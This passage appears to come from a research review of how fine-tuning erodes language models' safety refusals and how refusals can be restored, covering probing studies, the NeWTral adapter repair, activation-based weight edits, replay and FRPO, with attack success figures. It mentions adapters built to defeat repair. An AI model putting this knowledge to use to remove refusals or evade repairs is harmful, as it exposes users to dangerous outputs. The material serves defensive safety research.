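A model that stops refusing may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them and answer anyway. Cao and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on each original chat model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. Using the activity at the end of each request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 models, including one that answered 91.7% of the harmful ones.

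The models differed just before they began their answers, where those with weakened refusals typically kept only 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the others. This suggests that fine-tuning weakened the link between recognising harm and refusing. However, a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Recognition also weakened somewhat, as the separation at the end of the request fell to 84% of its original size on requests from new sources. Still, strengthening an existing link should be easier than teaching the model what is harmful.

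### Translating unsafe weights into safe ones

*You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) introduces NeWTral, a system for repairing LoRA adapters, the pairs of thin matrices that LoRA trains for each layer. It is designed for someone who has downloaded a finished adapter and has neither its training data nor any safety data. NeWTral takes only the adapter's weights as input and outputs a new adapter of the same size.

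NeWTral learned from pairs of adapters in eight domains: medicine, mathematics, finance, law, academic subjects, physics, biomedicine and chemistry. For each domain, Arazzi and colleagues collected about ten datasets and trained two adapters on each. They trained the unsafe adapter on the domain data alone, and the safe one on the same data plus a public collection of safety examples. They then trained NeWTral's networks to turn the unsafe weights into the safe ones, using eight pairs per domain for training and two more for testing.

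Two kinds of network gave useful but opposite results. A cautious one made small changes, which preserved knowledge but left many harmful requests answered. An aggressive one made large changes, which blocked more requests but damaged knowledge. NeWTral therefore mixes their outputs:

$$W_{\text{repaired}}=(1-g)\,W_{\text{cautious}}+g\,W_{\text{aggressive}}.$$

A small router network chooses $g$, between 0 and 1, for each matrix. Its only inputs are six numbers, such as the spread of the weights and the position of the layer. Its training penalises distance from the cautious output and from the safe adapter equally, so the best $g$ would be one half even if the aggressive network reproduced the safe adapter exactly. The average values of $g$ were 0.18 to 0.30.

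Arazzi and colleagues measured safety with two automatic classifiers and a search for common refusal phrases. To measure domain knowledge, they asked harmless questions and scored how similar the repaired model's answers were to the unrepaired model's, a measure they call knowledge retention. A separate model marked the answers right or wrong. Even very different answers score well above zero on the similarity scale. On Llama-3.1-8B, using the aggressive network alone cut accuracy by 34 points, but retention was still about 66%.

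Across seven models with 7 to 72 billion weights, NeWTral reduced average attack success from about 70% to 13%. Retention was about 88%, and accuracy fell by 3.7 points. The safe adapters did better, with attack success of 1.4% and an accuracy loss of 2.8 points, but making them requires both kinds of data.

Arazzi and colleagues used models that had only been pretrained and had never learned to refuse. This ensures that any refusals come from the adapter, but it also means that NeWTral added a missing behaviour rather than restoring a lost one. Using NeWTral on a chat model would require new training pairs made for that model.

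### Leaving out a fine-tuning domain

Those results are for new adapters in familiar domains. To test unseen domains, Arazzi and colleagues used four of the seven models and left academic subjects, biomedicine and chemistry out of NeWTral's training, one at a time. Before repair, attacks on the adapters in these domains succeeded 56.5% to 87.7% of the time.

| Model | Attack success before repair | After repair, all domains in training | Added by leaving the domain out (points) | Change in knowledge retention (points) | Estimated share recovered |
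|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.4% | 22.2% | +2.9 | −0.4 | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.9% | 7.2% | +6.7 | +1.6 | 79% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 66.4% | 5.1% | +0.7 | +2.1 | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.8% | 17.0% | +5.1 | +0.4 | 67% |

These attack success rates come from one of the classifiers, Llama Guard. The share recovered is measured on a scale where the unrepaired adapter is 0% and its safe partner is 100%. The estimate is rough because the before and after figures are averages over all eight domains, while the effect of leaving a domain out is averaged over three. Even so, the repair transferred far better than the planning network, which closed about 5% of the gap in unseen domains.

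Small differences in this table mean little. Scored with the other classifier, the Qwen model was 2.5 points safer when the domain was left out. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, leaving the domain out raised the attack success rate by almost 7 points with both classifiers. That increase is about as large as the rate that remained after the ordinary repair, so leaving the domain out may have roughly doubled the number of failures.

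### Why the repair transfers

Transfer would be easy to explain if the left-out domains closely resembled the others. Arazzi and colleagues checked this by measuring the cosine similarity between the weight changes that adapters make in different domains. Unrelated changes have a similarity of about 0, and the average over all pairs of domains was 0.141. Academic subjects (0.111) and chemistry (0.105) overlapped least with the other domains, and biomedicine was about average. By this measure, the left-out domains were not unusually similar to the others. Medicine stayed in the training data when biomedicine was left out, though, so leaving out both would be a stricter test.

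Arazzi and colleagues also compared the safety corrections, which are the differences between each unsafe adapter and its safe partner. Corrections in different domains had an average similarity of only 0.028. They conclude that each domain needs its own correction, and that this is why repairs based on one fixed direction in weight space do poorly. If so, it is unclear how training on seven domains enabled NeWTral to correct an eighth.

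The measurement may exaggerate how different the corrections are. An unsafe adapter and its safe partner have a similarity of only 0.207, although both were trained on the same domain data. The correction therefore consists largely of removing one adapter's weights and adding another's. Corrections for law and medicine would look unrelated even if the part that produces refusals were identical. Training two adapters without safety examples, on the same data but from different random starting weights, would show how large this effect is.

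The aggressive network's outputs suggest a simpler explanation. They had a similarity of 0.909 across domains, while the real safe adapters had a similarity of 0.085. The network had evidently learned to turn every adapter into nearly the same generic safe one, which should work about as well in an unseen domain as in a familiar one. The cautious network keeps most of the original weights, which protects knowledge in any domain, and the router receives only summary statistics. Little of the system therefore depends on having been trained on the domain.

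The safety behaviour is also the same in every domain. Every safe adapter learned refusal from the same safety collection, and Cao and colleagues cite evidence that models can already distinguish harmful requests after pretraining. In planning, by contrast, each domain had its own rules. Replacing the router with a single fixed $g$ and repeating the left-out runs would be one test of this explanation. If the results barely changed, any tailoring of NeWTral's repairs to each domain would not matter for transfer.

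### What three of eight domains can establish

Arazzi and colleagues report the left-out results only as averages over the three domains. An average loss of 6.7 points could mean a loss of about 7 points in each domain, or 20 in one and none in the others. Chemistry should have its own figure because the expert knowledge in that domain is often the dangerous part. Even with chemistry in the training data, the cautious network refused only 40% of harmful chemistry requests, and the full system refused 77%.

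Three successes would also be weak evidence about new domains. If the repair failed in half of all possible domains, it would still succeed in all three randomly chosen domains one time in eight. Using four models does not help, because they share the same three domains. Law and finance, where the cautious and aggressive networks behaved very differently, are among the five domains never left out. The test requests also include a general set that does not depend on the domain, which makes transfer look easier.

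The leave-one-domain-out test changed the subject but kept the training recipe. When Arazzi and colleagues repaired 14 adapters that other people had published on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the rate of coherent harmful answers fell only from 49.2% to 34.9%. Twelve adapters improved and two got worse, by 4 and 6 points. Some of the weaker result comes from a mismatch, since five of the adapters were made for chat models. But a new author and recipe seem to be a bigger obstacle than a new subject. NeWTral also offers no protection against a publisher who deliberately designs an adapter to defeat it.

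### Using the original model's refusals

Someone who fine-tunes a chat model has an advantage over someone who downloads an adapter, because the original model still refuses harmful requests. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) finds the direction in the original model's internal activity that separates harmful from harmless requests. It then edits the fine-tuned model's weights, without further training, to strengthen that direction, mainly for harmful requests.

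Attack success on harmful finance requests fell from 71.8% to 7.0% in a finance version of Gemma 2, but only from 8.5% to 7.1% in a finance version of Llama 2. Scores on domain tests changed by at most 3.3 points across the medical, legal and finance models. One direction can therefore help in several domains. This is compatible with the findings of Arazzi and colleagues, who are describing weights and also find that refusal follows roughly a single direction in the model's activity. Chhabra and colleagues tuned the strength of the edit for each model, so these results do not show how well one setting would transfer to a new domain.

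If the developer still has the training data, mixing in safety examples, a form of replay, works better than repairing the model afterwards. In Arazzi and colleagues' comparison, it left attack success at 2.0%, compared with 10.5% for the repair method NeWTral. Nikkumbh and colleagues found that repeating just 47 of the original model's refusals in the training data reduced the damage in Korean, but the model also refused more harmless requests.

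Repairs are hard to compare across studies. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) count more than thirty methods and note that researchers typically test each one on their own damaged model with their own judge. They built a software library that runs different kinds of repair under the same tests.

### Protecting refusals before fine-tuning

The developer of the original model can also try to make its refusals harder to lose. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, changed the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to refuse. Ordinary GRPO raises the average reward of the current model. Their method, FRPO, raises the lowest average reward among all models within a certain KL divergence of the current one, since later fine-tuning will probably produce one of those. They show that this amounts to maximising

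$$-\lambda\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward for an answer and a smaller $\lambda$ puts more weight on bad answers. Suppose one model always earns 0.9, while another earns 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. Their averages are equal, but with $\lambda=0.2$ the formula gives 0.9 for the consistent model and 0.45 for the other. FRPO would favour the consistent one, because a small change could make its rival's occasional failures much more common.

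Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral and Qwen models to refuse, using either FRPO or GRPO, then fine-tuned them on Alpaca and on school mathematics. The FRPO models kept more of their refusals. With Mistral, this held across 48 combinations of data and training settings. After fine-tuning, the FRPO version of Mistral scored 56.2% in mathematics and the GRPO version 55.5%, so the protection did not come from learning less.

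FRPO can also protect ordinary skills. When Sabbaghi and colleagues taught models mathematics and then fine-tuned them on code, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 73.0% to 42.3% with GRPO, but only to 64.5% with FRPO at the best of the seven values of $\lambda$ they tried. The two methods had almost identical coding scores.

FRPO uses no examples from the later fine-tuning, so in principle it does not matter which domain comes next. But Sabbaghi and colleagues chose $\lambda$ for the safety tests partly by fine-tuning on Alpaca, which they also used in the main comparison, and those tests did not include fine-tuning on medicine, law or chemistry. FRPO also protects only against changes of limited size, and developers have to apply it before the fine-tuning that might weaken refusals. To see whether FRPO or later repair works better in new domains, researchers could fine-tune an FRPO model and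 an ordinary chat model on Arazzi and colleagues' eight domains, then repair only the ordinary one.
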